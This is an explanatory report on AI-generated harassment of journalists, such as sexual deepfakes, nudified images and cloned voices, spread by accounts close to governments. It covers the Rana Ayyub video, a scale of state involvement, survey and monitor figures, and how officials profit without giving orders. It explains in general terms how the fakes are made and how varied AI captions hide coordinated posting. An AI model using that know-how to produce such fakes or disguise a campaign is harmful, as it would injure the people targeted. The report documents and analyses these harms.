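# AI-generated harassment of journalists by accounts close to governments

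## What is synthetic harassment, and when is it close to the state?

Synthetic harassment is the abuse of a person using images, video, audio or text made or altered with generative AI. Much of it consists of deepfakes, which are AI-made videos, images or recordings that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Journalists are among the targets, and the material used against women reporters is often sexual. Some of the accounts that spread it support a government. Such an account is state-adjacent if it serves the government's interests and has some tie to it, such as payment, contact, a party role or an official's endorsement, without being openly official. The hardest thing to establish is usually whether a tie exists and how strong it is, and an early case in India shows why.

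### The Ayyub video

Rana Ayyub is an investigative journalist in Mumbai and a critic of India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). On 20 April 2018, a tweet falsely quoted her as supporting child rapists. Messages calling for her rape and murder followed, and someone posted her phone number and home address, according to *UN experts call on India to protect journalist Rana Ayyub from online hate campaign* (2018). A pornographic video appeared after that.

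Ayyub described the video a year later to The World (2019), an American public radio programme. Someone in the BJP warned her on WhatsApp that something disturbing was on its way and asked her not to react. The clip showed her face on another woman's body, and she stopped watching after three or four frames. Her hair is curly and the hair in the video was not, but she thought an ordinary viewer would see the face and assume it was her. Within hours people were sending her screenshots, and some offered to pay her for sex. She went to hospital with palpitations and stayed off Twitter and Facebook for two to three months.

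She recalls that one of the party's leaders shared the video on Twitter and that about 200,000 shares followed. That figure comes from her memory, and outsiders can't count forwards in private WhatsApp chats. She says the video reached her father's and brother's phones.

Ayyub told The World that she had no idea who made the deepfake, but that the people circulating it came from the ruling party. *Incident 769* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the culprits only as "Deepfake creators". Ayyub says officers in New Delhi refused to take her complaint ("It's just a porn video") and had investigated nothing a year later. The UN experts, however, record that police began investigating the threats ten days after she complained, so officers may have refused only her complaint about the video.

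It is therefore unknown who made the video, what software they used, and whether anyone ordered or paid for it. Ayyub's report of who spread it is first-hand, since the posts and screenshots came to her, but it is one witness's account. Her conclusion that the video was a message from the party is an inference from who shared it.

### How people make the fakes

The wrong hair is consistent with how face swaps worked in 2018. The software trained a neural network on pictures of the performer and the target. One part of the network learned to reduce any face to a short numerical description of its expression, angle and lighting, and another learned to draw each person's face from such a description. The user then fed in frames of the performer, and the network drew the target's face in the same pose. The hair, neck and body remained the performer's. This took hundreds of pictures of the target,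 a good graphics card and many hours of training, sometimes days. It cost little because much of the code was on public code-sharing sites, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

Newer face-swap models are trained in advance on a very large number of faces and can reproduce a new one from a single photograph. By 2023, a free program could put a face from one picture into a whole video without the user having to train a model.

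Nudification means using AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude or sexual image. An image generator replaces the clothed parts of the picture with whatever its training makes most plausible for that pose, skin tone and light. The result reveals nothing about the person's body, because the software has no image of it. DeepNude, an app that appeared in 2019, did this from one photograph in about half a minute. Its maker withdrew it within days, but others copied the idea, and video generators can now animate these images.

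Voice cloning separates what a speaker says from how they sound. A model trained on thousands of voices converts a sample of someone's speech into a numerical profile of pitch, timbre and rhythm, then uses that profile to generate speech from any text in the same voice. In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that needed a sample of three seconds. Radio and television reporters usually have hours of clean recordings available to the public.

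Making a fake used to take hundreds of pictures and days of coding, but now takes one picture and a few minutes with an app or a website. Julie Posetti, a journalism professor who studies online violence against women, told City St George's in *UN Women report on online violence against women in public life* that AI-assisted "virtual rape" is "now at the fingertips of perpetrators". In a talk reported by One Man and His Blog (2026), she partly blamed platforms and developers for making it so easy to go from generating a fake to publishing it.

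In 2018 a passable face swap suggested that its maker had patience and hardware, but today even a good one is not evidence of a budget, a team or a government. Ayyub wondered afterwards whether she had been wrong to post personal photographs on Instagram, but withholding them would not protect a reporter now, because a byline portrait is enough to make a fake.

### Three uses of a journalist's likeness

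*Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)*, from the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), sorts these fakes by purpose. The most common is fraud, by swindlers who want viewers' money and have no particular quarrel with the journalist. They use a familiar television presenter's likeness to sell food supplements or financial services, or fake the presenter's arrest to get viewers to click on a fraudulent link. They often pay to promote the posts, and one journalist may face hundreds at once. Many journalists learn of the fakes from relatives, or from angry strangers who have lost money.

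Other fakes make journalists appear to say things they never said. In September 2025, a manipulated video on Facebook appeared to show the Portuguese presenter Pedro Benevides accusing the government of plotting with drug companies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Two years earlier, just before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording made it sound as if the journalist Monika Tódová and a political leader were about to rig the vote. The aim may be to make a falsehood credible, to discredit the journalist, or both, as in the Slovak recording.

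In July 2026, the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM described a fake broadcast of the news channel NDTV in *How Pro-Pak X Handles Used AI-Driven Deepfakes To Exploit CJP Protests*. The anchor Shiv Aroor appeared to claim that the founder of an Indian protest movement had taken money from a Pakistani politician. "Pro-Pak" describes what the accounts post, so a tie to Pakistan's government would need separate proof. The same caution applies to "state-aligned", the term that the researcher Courtney Radsch uses in a report for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which MJRC summarised in *Courtney Radsch Writes OSCE Report on AI and State-Aligned Disinformation Campaigns*. Taken literally, the term can include accounts that the government doesn't know about.

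The remaining purpose is humiliation. Reporters Without Borders lists journalists depicted in fakes as pigs, as jihadists, or in military uniform during a war, and women journalists placed in invented sexual scenes. Campaigns mix different kinds of fakes. The Ayyub video was meant to humiliate her, but it followed a false tweet of the other kind, which attributed to her words she never said.

### Why humiliation works without deception

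A degrading image, such as a picture of a reporter as a pig, can be effective even on people who know it is fake. By contrast, a fraud fails once the viewer sees through it, and a false quotation usually does too.

While investigating deepfake websites, the British presenter Cathy Newman watched a video that put her face on a pornographic performer. She knew it was fake but still found it "haunting", the Roscommon Herald reported in *‘Haunting’ to see deepfake pornography of myself, says journalist Cathy Newman*. Nina Jankowicz, who researches disinformation, learned from a routine news alert that a deepfake pornography site had tagged her, she said in an interview carried by OPB, an American public broadcaster. Visitors to such sites know they are looking at fakes and go there to see them.

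The image can harm its target even if nobody believes it is real. It sexualises her in front of people she has to work and live with, and she cannot tell which of them have seen it. It also shows her that strangers can do this whenever they like. People already hostile to her can pass it around as what Reporters Without Borders calls "ammunition". Ayyub told The World that she kept quiet because she feared that anything she did would prompt someone to share the video again. A year later, people still replied to her posts by asking whether that was her in the video. An article in TechCentral argues that nobody can be impervious to personal attacks on a mass scale. This was true even of Ayyub, who says the government's earlier tactics had never broken her.

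Deception can still make things worse. Ayyub was at first bothered that an average viewer would believe the clip. But fact-checks and "AI-generated" labels only address whether people believe a video, and this one would still have been on her father's phone if it had been labeled.

### Four grades of state involvement

Any of these fakes could come from a private individual with a grudge. *State-Sponsored Trolling* (Nyst and Monaco, 2018), a report for the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, contains a scale that researchers can use to describe what changes when a government is involved. From late 2015, Nyst and Monaco examined campaigns against government critics through interviews, a literature review and, where they could get data, counts of posts. Their case studies cover seven countries. The cases mostly involve hashtags, threats, cartoons and doctored pictures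 from before cheap generative AI, but the scale also applies to AI-generated harassment because it concerns who is behind a campaign.

Deniability means an official can credibly disown a campaign because nobody can show that the official ordered, paid for or wrote it. Nyst and Monaco think states seek it deliberately. The attacks "appear organic by design", which frightens the target more and keeps the state at a distance. Their example is Nashi, a Russian youth group that did the Kremlin's bidding with money from business owners who wanted to please it. Even when members claimed credit for an attack, they were one step removed from the government. In remarks quoted by Boing Boing, Nyst said the "genius" of such attacks is that outsiders struggle to tell manufactured outrage from real public anger.

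Amplification is reposting, liking, linking or boosting that carries material to people who would not otherwise have seen it. It requires no part in making the material, so a minister who reposts a fake nude can truthfully deny having created it. In Turkey, 5,800 Twitter users sent 13,723 tweets against the journalist Ceyda Karan over three days, and two pro-government media figures, one with more than 560,000 followers, played a central part. The average of just over two tweets per account is consistent with a crowd of real people, but it does not show how many of the 5,800 were people. Some may have been bots, since Nyst and Monaco also cite a count of at least 18,000 bot accounts tweeting in favour of Turkey's president.

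Nyst and Monaco define their grades largely by example and don't set a standard of proof for each. The last column below shows the proof each definition would require.

| Grade | The government's part | What would prove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed | Its own staff, or groups it funds and directs, carry out the attack | Payrolls, insiders' testimony, or account and device records that tie the posts to those people |
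| Directed or coordinated | It tells outsiders whom to attack or what to post | The instruction or the contract, and posts that match it |
| Incited | Officials or their known proxies single out a target, and supporters attack without an instruction | A signal that came first, from someone whose cues supporters follow, and a surge of abuse soon after it |
| Endorsed afterwards | It approves, rewards or exploits an attack that others began | The approving act, and evidence that the official knew what he was approving |

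The upper two grades leave written records, which brought some of the cases to light. Ecuador's government gave a private company a contract to run a troll centre that attacked and monitored critics of the president. In Venezuela, a Telegram channel told subscribers to target Lorenzo Mendoza, the head of a large company, with the hashtag "Lorenzo is scarcity".

Lower on the scale of state involvement, the evidence is public but its meaning is open to argument. The Chinese government cited online abuse of a French journalist as a reason not to renew her visa, a very clear case of a government exploiting an attack. Nyst and Monaco assign the same grade to the case of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, whose Twitter account followed at least 26 known troll accounts and who hosted a reception that many of the trolls attended. Following an account is a much weaker act than refusing a visa. It may express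 approval, or a social media team's wish for loyal supporters.

The boundaries between grades are also unclear, and Nyst and Monaco call the mechanisms "often-overlapping". Diosdado Cabello, a former vice president of Venezuela, used his show on state television and a linked Telegram channel to promote a hashtag against an opposition politician. Nyst and Monaco classify that as incitement and the Mendoza campaign as direction, though in both cases followers used a hashtag supplied by a Telegram channel. The difference seems to be who ran the channel. Nyst and Monaco trace the Mendoza messages to the communications ministry's network and treat Cabello as a high-profile proxy.

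A more serious difficulty is that they sometimes treat a ruling party as the state. They list the BJP's "information technology" cell under executed campaigns. Their source describes a mix of volunteers and paid amateurs who received a daily messaging task and kept a "hit list" of mainstream journalists. If that is right, the party executed those campaigns. For the state to have done so, public money, public staff or an order from someone acting in public office would have to come into it. (Legal tests of state control are stricter still.)

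Nyst and Monaco argue that, for policy, the question of who is to blame should come before the question of who did it, and that a state bears responsibility for the effects on human rights at all four grades. That view of responsibility is defensible, but it is risky as a guide to evidence because it may lead readers to treat a "follow" and a place on the payroll as signs of the same thing. The scale is safer to use if each grade requires its own proof. Nyst and Monaco also chose their cases because a state link was visible, so the cases cannot show how often similar harassment occurs without one.

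Generative AI probably makes the upper grades harder to prove. A troll centre needed staff with contracts and wages, which could be traced. Now one supporter with a phone can produce the most damaging item in a campaign for free, and the only traces may be on that phone.

### The scale applied

On the evidence so far, the Ayyub video reaches only the lowest grade, and even that is uncertain. If a BJP leader shared it, as Ayyub recalls, then a ruling-party politician endorsed it. Whether the state also endorsed it depends on what office that politician held, and The World's interview does not name the politician.

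Incitement is plausible but unproven. In her New York Times essay *In India, Journalists Face Slut-Shaming and Rape Threats* (2018), Ayyub wrote that she had been the target of an "apparently coordinated" campaign for years, and that Modi and several ministers emboldened the mob by following its members. That is general encouragement, whereas proof of incitement would need a signal about her from someone with standing, shortly before the video spread. The evidence that the party directed or carried out the harassment shows only that it had the capacity to do so. It had a cell that reportedly kept lists of journalists to attack, but no public evidence connects the cell to this video.

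The police inaction is only weak further evidence of a link to the state, because officers dismiss complaints about sexual fakes often enough that no political explanation is needed. City St George's reports that 24 per cent of women who had reported online violence felt that the police blamed them for it.

Suppose a party volunteer makes a sexual deepfake of a reporter and posts it without anyone asking him to. Eight months later the party is in government, and a ministry hires him for its press office. The state had no part in the harassment when it happened, so nothing that happens later can make it state-executed or state-directed. The appointment may be an endorsement if whoever hired him knew about the deepfake and either valued it or did not mind. But the ministry may equally have hired him for his canvassing. Useful evidence would include the hiring file, messages about his online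 work, and whether equally active volunteers who had harassed nobody also got jobs.

Giving a government job to someone who has harassed a journalist could endorse that attack and, if it is part of a visible pattern, help incite new ones. Nyst and Monaco found that members of a pro-government youth group in Azerbaijan posted in bulk because they believed it improved their chances of a government position. In the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte's campaign had around 500 online volunteers, and key ones got government jobs after he won. Volunteers who have seen a few such appointments need little prompting to join in new attacks.

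A second invented case takes place higher up in government. A ministry's press officer runs a private group chat with forty friendly influencers. She posts a link to a reporter's article and writes, "She's at it again." Within an hour, one member has put the reporter's portrait through a nudification app and published the result, and thirty others have reposted it. The press officer says nothing more, and the minister later says that the ministry condemns all abuse.

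No message in the chat orders anything, so this does not appear to be direction. Incitement fits better. Her signal was private, which makes it stronger evidence than a speech would be, because she chose her audience, but nobody outside will know of it unless a member leaks the chat. The group's history could move the case closer to direction. If the same four words had come before attacks on three other reporters, and she had thanked the members each time, the words would effectively be an instruction. But she could say, perhaps truthfully, that she never expected a fake nude if the chat had previously produced nothing worse than rude replies.

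## How many journalists are targeted, and with what effects?

Nobody knows how many journalists have been targeted in the way Rana Ayyub was. The available figures come mostly from one survey of women in public life and from press-freedom monitors (organisations that record attacks on journalists), and neither source gives a rate for journalists as a whole. The survey is more useful on the effects of abuse, and the monitors' records are more useful on what the fakes look like.

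### The UN Women survey

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of people who work in human rights, activism and journalism. A team led by Julie Posetti ran it online from 27 August to 13 November 2025, in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. It drew 1,588 valid responses, and the published results cover the 874 people who answered all the key questions. They included 641 women from 119 countries. About 350 of the women were journalists or other media workers, though the number varies by question because respondents could skip most questions.

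*Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results: 19.4 per cent of the women journalists who answered, about 61 of 314, said they had experienced online violence that involved AI. A second *Tipping point* report (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that 4.5 per cent, about 16 of 353 women, had been the target of deepfakes or manipulated images.

News coverage often gives higher figures because it reports the results for all 641 women, and journalists reported less of this abuse than the other groups. UN News (2026), for example, gave 6 per cent for deepfakes. The figure for deepfakes or manipulated images was 8.4 per cent among human rights defenders and activists, and 9.7 per cent among writers and other public communicators, a group that includes influencers.

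The gap between 61 women and 16 women comes partly from the two questions covering different things. The first asked whether, to the best of the respondent's knowledge, any of the abuse had involved AI. She could say yes because of machine-written insults, a cloned voice or a group of accounts she took for bots, and the published results don't break the answers down. The second question covered "manipulated" pictures as well as deepfakes, so some of the 16 may have been reporting images edited by hand.

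The survey also cannot show how many of the women had been put into sexual fakes, because its deepfake question does not separate these from false quotations or fraudulent advertisements. A woman whose photograph someone had nudified might have ticked the deepfake box, the box for non-consensual sharing of personal images, or both. Of the women journalists, 9.1 per cent ticked the box for non-consensual sharing.

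Relying on respondents to recognise AI leads to both overcounting and undercounting. Few people can tell whether a person or a program wrote a threatening message, and a victim may blame AI for a crude cut-and-paste job. Women also cannot report fakes they don't know about. Nina Jankowicz found out about hers only through a news alert, which would not have picked up fakes shared in a private chat group.

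Sixteen is also a small number to base a percentage on. Even if the 353 women had been a random sample of the world's women journalists, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 3 and 7 per cent. They were not, so the uncertainty is greater.

### What the abuse does to journalists

Of the 344 women journalists, 24.7 per cent (about 85) said that a doctor had diagnosed them with anxiety or depression, or treated them for it, in connection with online violence, and 12.8 per cent (about 44) said the same of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The 344 include women who had experienced no online violence at work. About 265 had experienced it, and if all 85 are among them, doctors diagnosed or treated about one in three of the women attacked for anxiety or depression.

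The women themselves attributed their illness to the abuse. That matters most for PTSD, which some reporters develop from covering wars and crimes. But the survey would also miss anyone who was ill and could not see a doctor, which is likely to be common in a sample from 119 countries.

Self-censorship was more widespread than illness. Some 45 per cent of women journalists said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence, and 22 per cent said they did so at work. Self-censorship at work is arguably more serious for the public, because it means a reporter has dropped or softened something that readers would otherwise have seen. A reporter who holds back only on social media may still publish the same investigation.

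One of the women, an Indian environmental journalist, wrote that thousands of WhatsApp forwards had spread false allegations about her after right-wing groups called her a traitor. Local activists who had seen the posts then confronted her relatives, and she began to withdraw from investigative reporting. Another journalist, who also works as a community organiser, said she had resigned in December 2023 because she could no longer cope with the pressure, and that without a salary she was living on rice porridge.

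Neither woman mentioned AI. The survey's figures on effects cover online violence of every kind, including ordinary insults and threats, and Posetti and colleagues do not report separately on the women who had been targeted with deepfakes. The survey therefore does not show that synthetic harassment gives a quarter of its targets anxiety or depression. The true proportion might be higher, given how Ayyub and Cathy Newman described their reactions.

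### Has it got worse since 2020?

The 2025 survey repeated questions from a 2020 survey that Posetti and others ran for a study that UNESCO published. The 2020 survey covered only journalists, so only journalists' answers can be compared between the two.

| Women journalists who said that they | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| had experienced online violence in their work | 73% | 75% |
| censored themselves on social media because of it | 30% | 45% |
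| had suffered offline harm connected with it | 20% | 42% |

The change in the top row is too small to be statistically significant, but the other two changes are large. The question about "offline harm" covered verbal harassment as well as physical assault and stalking, so a journalist who was insulted in the street is counted the same as one who was beaten.

The 2020 and 2025 figures come from different but overlapping samples of women. Participants from 2020 who had agreed to further research received an invitation in 2025, so some women answered both times and others only once. This distinction tends to get lost when the findings are retold. According to the Manila Bulletin's *New report shows rise in violence against women journalists* (2025), Posetti said that the "tally of cases" of real-world harm had more than doubled. The share of respondents who reported any such harm doubled,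 but nobody counted the cases.

The make-up of the samples probably changed too. In 2025 the team also recruited through human rights and activist networks, and respondents could choose more than one profession. The three professional groups total 829, but only 641 women took part, so many of the journalists must also have been activists or public communicators. Women who campaign as well as report may well attract more hostility.

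The question on offline harm also has no starting date, so a woman who answered in both years had five more years in which she could have been harmed. The share reporting such harm could therefore rise among the same people even if attacks became no more frequent.

Posetti and colleagues found statistically significant increases in both self-censorship and offline harm. Two random samples from an unchanged population would very rarely differ this much by chance, but the tests cannot rule out that the increases reflect a change in who answered.

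The share of women who had experienced any online violence barely changed between 2020 and 2025. This is some evidence against that explanation, because the share should have risen if the 2025 survey had simply reached more heavily abused women. It isn't conclusive, since a yes-or-no question doesn't measure how severe the abuse was. A real increase still seems more likely, but its size is unknown. It is also unknown how much of the increase is due to AI, because the published comparison has no 2020 figure for AI-assisted abuse.

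### How the sampling affects the figures

The team used purposive sampling, choosing whom to approach because they fit the subject, and distributed the survey through the trusted networks of UN Women, UNESCO, the International Center for Journalists and their partners. It also used snowball sampling, in which recipients pass the survey on to others they know. Restricting distribution was sensible because trolls could have flooded an open survey with invented answers. But nobody knows how many women saw the link and ignored it, and those women may differ from the ones who answered.

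Suppose a survey link reaches 1,000 women journalists, of whom 100 have suffered AI-assisted abuse. Half of those 100 complete the survey because the subject concerns them, but only a fifth of the other 900 do. The survey then has 230 responses, 50 of them from targets, which gives a rate of 22 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent.

The survey may also underestimate how many journalists are targeted. Reporters who have left the profession because of abuse are hard to find through professional networks, and those who read only Turkish, Russian or Hindi could not have answered the survey. It is also unclear how the results were affected by the 714 people who began the survey but did not answer all the key questions. Some may have had nothing to report and lost interest, while others may have found the questions too painful.

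Posetti and colleagues state that the results are "not generalizable", though they think many of the patterns may apply more widely. The survey shows that dozens of women journalists in one modest sample have faced AI-assisted abuse, and that serious illness and self-censorship are common among women who face online violence. It does not establish that one in five women journalists worldwide has suffered AI-assisted abuse. It also includes only about three women journalists per country, too few to compare countries.

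### What the press-freedom monitors have counted

Reporters Without Borders, which collects individual cases, identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries as targets of deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. It regards these as only the visible part of a larger problem. The count does not include the Slovak recording of September 2023, which the organization uses as an example, because it predates this period.

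The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide*, an AI-written entry in its catalogue of AI incidents, puts the share of cases involving women at 74 per cent. Reporters Without Borders describes fraud as the most common use of a journalist's likeness and gives no breakdown by sex for each use. Many of these women may therefore be presenters whose faces fraudsters used to sell food supplements, rather than targets of sexual deepfakes.

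The percentage also depends on the share of women among the journalists who could be targeted. If women made up half of the journalists whose faces are well known, 74 out of 100 would mean that a woman's risk was nearly three times a man's. If they made up two-thirds, her risk would be about 1.4 times his. Nobody has published women's actual share of this group.

Reporters Without Borders does not explain in its guide for journalists whether targets came forward or staff went looking for cases, or how anyone established that a video was AI-made. The trade publication Digiday reported in *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* that the organisation "documented and studied" the cases, which suggests that somebody examined each one. The figure of 100 is therefore probably sound as a minimum, but it doesn't help with estimating a total.

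The Dutch organisation Free Press Unlimited has been more open about its method. For *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom*, it searched Mapping Media Freedom, a European database to which journalists report incidents, for cases between 2022 and 2026 in which someone had used AI against a journalist. It found 58. The published categories account for 43 of them:

| Category | Incidents |
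| --- | --- |
| Scams that use the journalist's name or face | 17 |
| Russian disinformation | 16 |
| Sexual deepfakes | 5 |
| Political attacks on the journalist | 5 |
| Not assigned in the published review | 15 |

In the two largest categories, the journalist is mainly a means of fooling other people, though Free Press Unlimited calls all 58 incidents "AI-facilitated violence". For example, Gabriel Mellqvist, who covers finance in Sweden, appeared in a fake advertisement for an investment platform. About 500 investors together lost some 500 million kronor (46 million euros), and his reputation suffered. Only ten of the incidents are clearly attempts to humiliate or intimidate a journalist. Including all 15 unassigned cases would raise that number to 25, which is still less than half.

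The database may undercount sexual deepfakes of journalists, because a case enters it only if the target finds the fake, decides to report it and knows where to report it. Fraudulent advertisements are easy to find because scammers pay to show them to as many people as possible. Sexual fakes may circulate on sites and in chats that the target never visits. A target who does find one may keep quiet, as Ayyub did, for fear of spreading it further.

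Free Press Unlimited's own search provides the best evidence that sexual deepfakes of journalists are under-reported. With "relatively little effort", the organisation found websites carrying explicit deepfakes of thirteen Dutch women, three of them journalists. By comparison, a database covering all of Europe over about four years contains five sexual cases. Free Press Unlimited also repeats an estimate that 96 to 98 per cent of all deepfakes online are sexual, while the share in its own sample is 9 per cent. Part of that difference must be real, since people also make sexual fakes of actresses and private individuals, but under-reporting surely explains some of it.

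Counts may also miss cases because some journalists see online abuse as an unavoidable part of having an audience and are unlikely to report it.

For the same reasons, an increase in recorded cases is hard to interpret. The partners behind Mapping Media Freedom documented 53 cases of gender-based violence against women media workers in EU member states and candidate countries in 2025, and the International Press Institute's *Women's Day* (2026) describes such violence as on the rise. It may well be, but a monitor that becomes better known, or that starts asking about AI, will record more cases even if nothing else has changed. Warnings of growth also came before most of the counting. In December 2023, *Distorted Reality* (Rowland, 2023) already described women journalists as "increasingly" the victims of deepfake campaigns.

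A recent count of politicians avoids one of these problems, because parliaments publish lists of their members and researchers can therefore calculate a rate. Saliou (2026) reports in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques* that the French group Agora Digitale found 138 women in the national parliaments of the European Union who had been targets of pornographic deepfakes, or 7.3 per cent of the roughly 1,900 women in those parliaments. No equivalent list of journalists exists, but a researcher could calculate a rate for a narrower group, such as every news presenter at Europe's public broadcasters. The result would still leave out fakes that stay in private chats.

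### Counting messages in Spain

*Shooting the Messenger?* (Peña-Fernández, Peña-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) counts abusive messages instead of victims. It covers 60,684 replies that users of X sent to 200 Spanish accounts between 18 and 31 July 2023, around a general election. The accounts, all with very large followings, were split equally between news outlets and individual journalists. The researchers translated the replies into English, used a language model to flag hate speech and checked the results by hand. They found 1,478 hostile replies, or 2.4 per cent of the total, about a third of which attacked somebody other than the journalist or outlet.

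This rate is compatible with the UN Women survey, in which 75 per cent of the women journalists had experienced online violence, because a small share of messages can reach a large share of journalists. The 100 journalists in the Spanish study averaged 309 replies each in two weeks. At the overall rate, seven or eight of those replies would be hostile, with around five aimed at the journalist. The abuse was unevenly spread, though, and one in three accounts received none.

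Men and women received similar proportions of hostile replies, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.84). The kind of abuse differed more. The researcher who sorted the messages could give each one several labels, and sexism accounted for 13 per cent of the labels on messages to women (28 of 213) and 2.7 per cent of those on messages to men (13 of 484). The article's text gives 5.9 per cent for men, but its table shows that this is the figure for both sexes together. Peña-Fernández and colleagues treat the gap as a trend, not a firm finding, because the numbers are small. Abuse of two or three well-known women over a few days could have produced most of the 28 labels.

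The result on senders' politics is firmer. The researchers inferred each sender's leanings from the insults, so someone who called a journalist a "facha" (fascist) counted as left-wing. The left accounted for 44 per cent of the hostility and the right for 32 per cent, with the rest unclear. Left-wing hostility fell about equally on men and women, while right-wing hostility fell significantly more on women.

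Women journalists in this study's sample did not get more abuse than men, but the content of the abuse was different, which a count of abusive posts alone would have missed. The study covers only very prominent journalists during a heated election, and the researchers did not look at the posts that people were replying to. A more basic limit for studying synthetic harassment is that the model processes only text, so it would not detect a fake nude posted without a caption.

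### Why the figures cannot be added together

| Source | What it counts | Out of how many | How a case gets in | Evidence that AI was used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Women survey | Women journalists who say it has happened to them | 314 (AI-assisted abuse) or 353 (deepfakes) | A woman gets the link and answers the key questions | Her own judgement |
| Reporters Without Borders | Journalists (at least 100) | Unknown | Not explained | Not explained |
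| Free Press Unlimited | Incidents (58) | Unknown | Someone reports it to the database, and a reviewer identifies it as AI-related | The reviewer's reading of the report |
| Peña-Fernández and colleagues | Hostile replies on X (1,478) | 60,684 replies | Software flags the text and a researcher confirms it | None, as the study did not look for AI |

Each source would count the same harassment differently. If scammers put a Madrid television reporter's face in 200 advertisements, a stranger made a sexual deepfake of her and forty people insulted her on X, Reporters Without Borders would count her as one journalist. The European database might list two incidents, one or none, depending on what she reported. The UN Women survey would include her as one of several hundred women, but only if someone had sent her the link. A study of replies would count forty hostile messages and might miss both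 the advertisements and the deepfake.

Adding the 100 journalists to the 58 incidents would mix two units and count some people twice, because both collections cover Europe in 2024 and 2025. Comparing the percentages would also be misleading, because 74 per cent is the share of women in one group of known targets, while 4.5 per cent is the share of a group of women who reported being targets.

### Do any of the figures record a link to a state?

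The review by Free Press Unlimited connects 16 incidents with Russian disinformation but does not set out the evidence for each. In 2024, for example, a deepfake showed the France 24 presenter Julien Fanciulli announcing that President Macron had postponed a trip to Kyiv because of an assassination plot. A site belonging to Portal Kombat, a network of at least 193 websites that recycle pro-Russian material, published the video, and other pro-Russian sites spread it. Free Press Unlimited writes that organisations funded by the Russian government are behind such websites.

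These cases also differ from Ayyub's. The people who faked Fanciulli's broadcast needed a French journalist whom viewers trusted to make a story about Ukraine believable, and nothing in the review suggests that he had provoked them. The review mentions no state link for any of the five sexual deepfakes.

Her case most resembles that of Dinko Gruhonjić, a Serbian journalist who holds a position in a local press-freedom organisation. In an AI-manipulated video from 2024, he appeared to speak favourably of a connection with a notorious war criminal. Established news outlets shared the video, and death threats followed. Nationalist parties used it to accuse him of treason, but it was not clear who had made it. On Nyst and Monaco's scale, this could count as an endorsement after the fact if any of those parties held power. Nothing in the review supports a higher grade.

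The Spanish study recorded the political slant of abuse, not whether it was tied to the government. Spain had a left-led government in July 2023, so the right-wing users who singled out women were more likely to oppose it than to support it.

Posetti and colleagues promised that the next report on the UN Women survey would analyse the characteristics and behaviour of perpetrators, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. In October 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *How Big Tech unleashed a new wave of misogyny against journalists*, an interview with Posetti, still cited in its introduction the survey's finding that offline harm had risen from one-fifth to 42 per cent. Posetti has separately criticised government leaders, including President Trump, for attacking women journalists personally, but those were her own remarks to reporters and not a result of the survey.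 The promised analysis will presumably depend on what respondents could see of their attackers. They usually cannot tell whether someone is paid to run an account, even if it has a party flag in its profile and praises the president every day.

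## How can officials benefit from a campaign without ordering it?

Someone who runs an account that praises the president every day may not be paid to do so. They can learn from the president's speeches which journalists he dislikes, make an AI-generated fake of one of them, and post it in the hope that he notices. If the president reposts it, he benefits from an attack that he can truthfully say he did not order or pay for. The 2025 campaign against the Argentine journalist Julia Mengolini may have worked this way, although she believes that President Javier Milei led it and that public money paid for it.

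### The usual sequence

A typical campaign has six steps. An official who joins in the later steps gets much of the benefit, while the people who acted earlier take most of the legal risk.

| Step | Who bears the risk | What trace it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An official calls a reporter, or reporters in general, an enemy | The official, but only slightly, since his supporters like it | A dated public statement |
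| A supporter makes the fake | The maker, if anyone identifies them | Files on the maker's phone or computer, and perhaps the records of an online AI service |
| Small accounts post it | The account holders, if the platform reveals who they are | Posts that their owners may soon delete, and the platform's login records |
| Large accounts carry it | Their owners, who have a name and sometimes an office to lose | Public posts with times on them |
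| An official reposts it or comments | The official, more in politics than in court | A comment under his name, or a repost that he can undo |
| The government disclaims it | Whoever issues the denial, if proof of an order turns up later | A statement that others can compare with the evidence |

An official is safest if he waits to see which posts spread before engaging with any of them. Supporters may post dozens of fakes and jokes about a reporter, most of which get little attention. He can also repost a joke about a fake without reposting the fake itself. His followers will then look for the fake, which won't appear on his account.

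Campaigns can skip steps or take them in another order. One person, such as a member of parliament who runs a popular political account, can also take part in more than one step.

Generative AI helps with posting as well as with making fake content. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people in Taiwan and India about political uses of AI. One Indian influencer said ChatGPT gave him more varied captions than a hired writer would. Variety mattered because fact-checkers who see many accounts post the same words conclude that somebody has paid for the hashtag. Indian operators still paid people to post, since labour was cheap. Varied wording would also make a coordinated attack on a reporter look like criticism from unconnected people.

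### What each side gains

A government that leaves violence to an informal militia gives up some control over the violence in exchange for being able to deny responsibility. An official who leaves harassment to online supporters makes a similar trade at much lower cost, because the supporters don't need weapons or wages. But the official has to get them to do what he wants without telling them to.

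Officials can encourage attacks on journalists by reposting them, without having to order any. A supporter with 300 followers gains a national audience when the president reposts their attack. Others who want the same reward can see what sort of post the president likes and use it as a guide for their own.

Paula Moreno, who heads the Argentine press-freedom monitor FOPEA, told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) that "when the higher-ups approve it, everything below is permitted" (*Argentinian journalism stifled by President Milei's public attacks, government repression*). She added that governors and mayors were copying the approach to silence dissent. This is her judgement, and nobody has measured how much abuse follows a presidential repost and how much would have happened anyway.

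Supporters may also hope for access or a job. In Argentina, the roles of online activist and official overlap. Canelo's (2026) article on the women in Milei's political elite describes Lilia Lemoine as both a national deputy and a political influencer. *Investigaciones abiertas para la construcción de evidencia* (Gillett, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a collection on gathering evidence from public sources, identifies a pseudonymous Twitter user known as "Juan Doe" as the government's director of digital communication. CPJ reports that a consultant to the president owns half of the news site La Derecha Diario.

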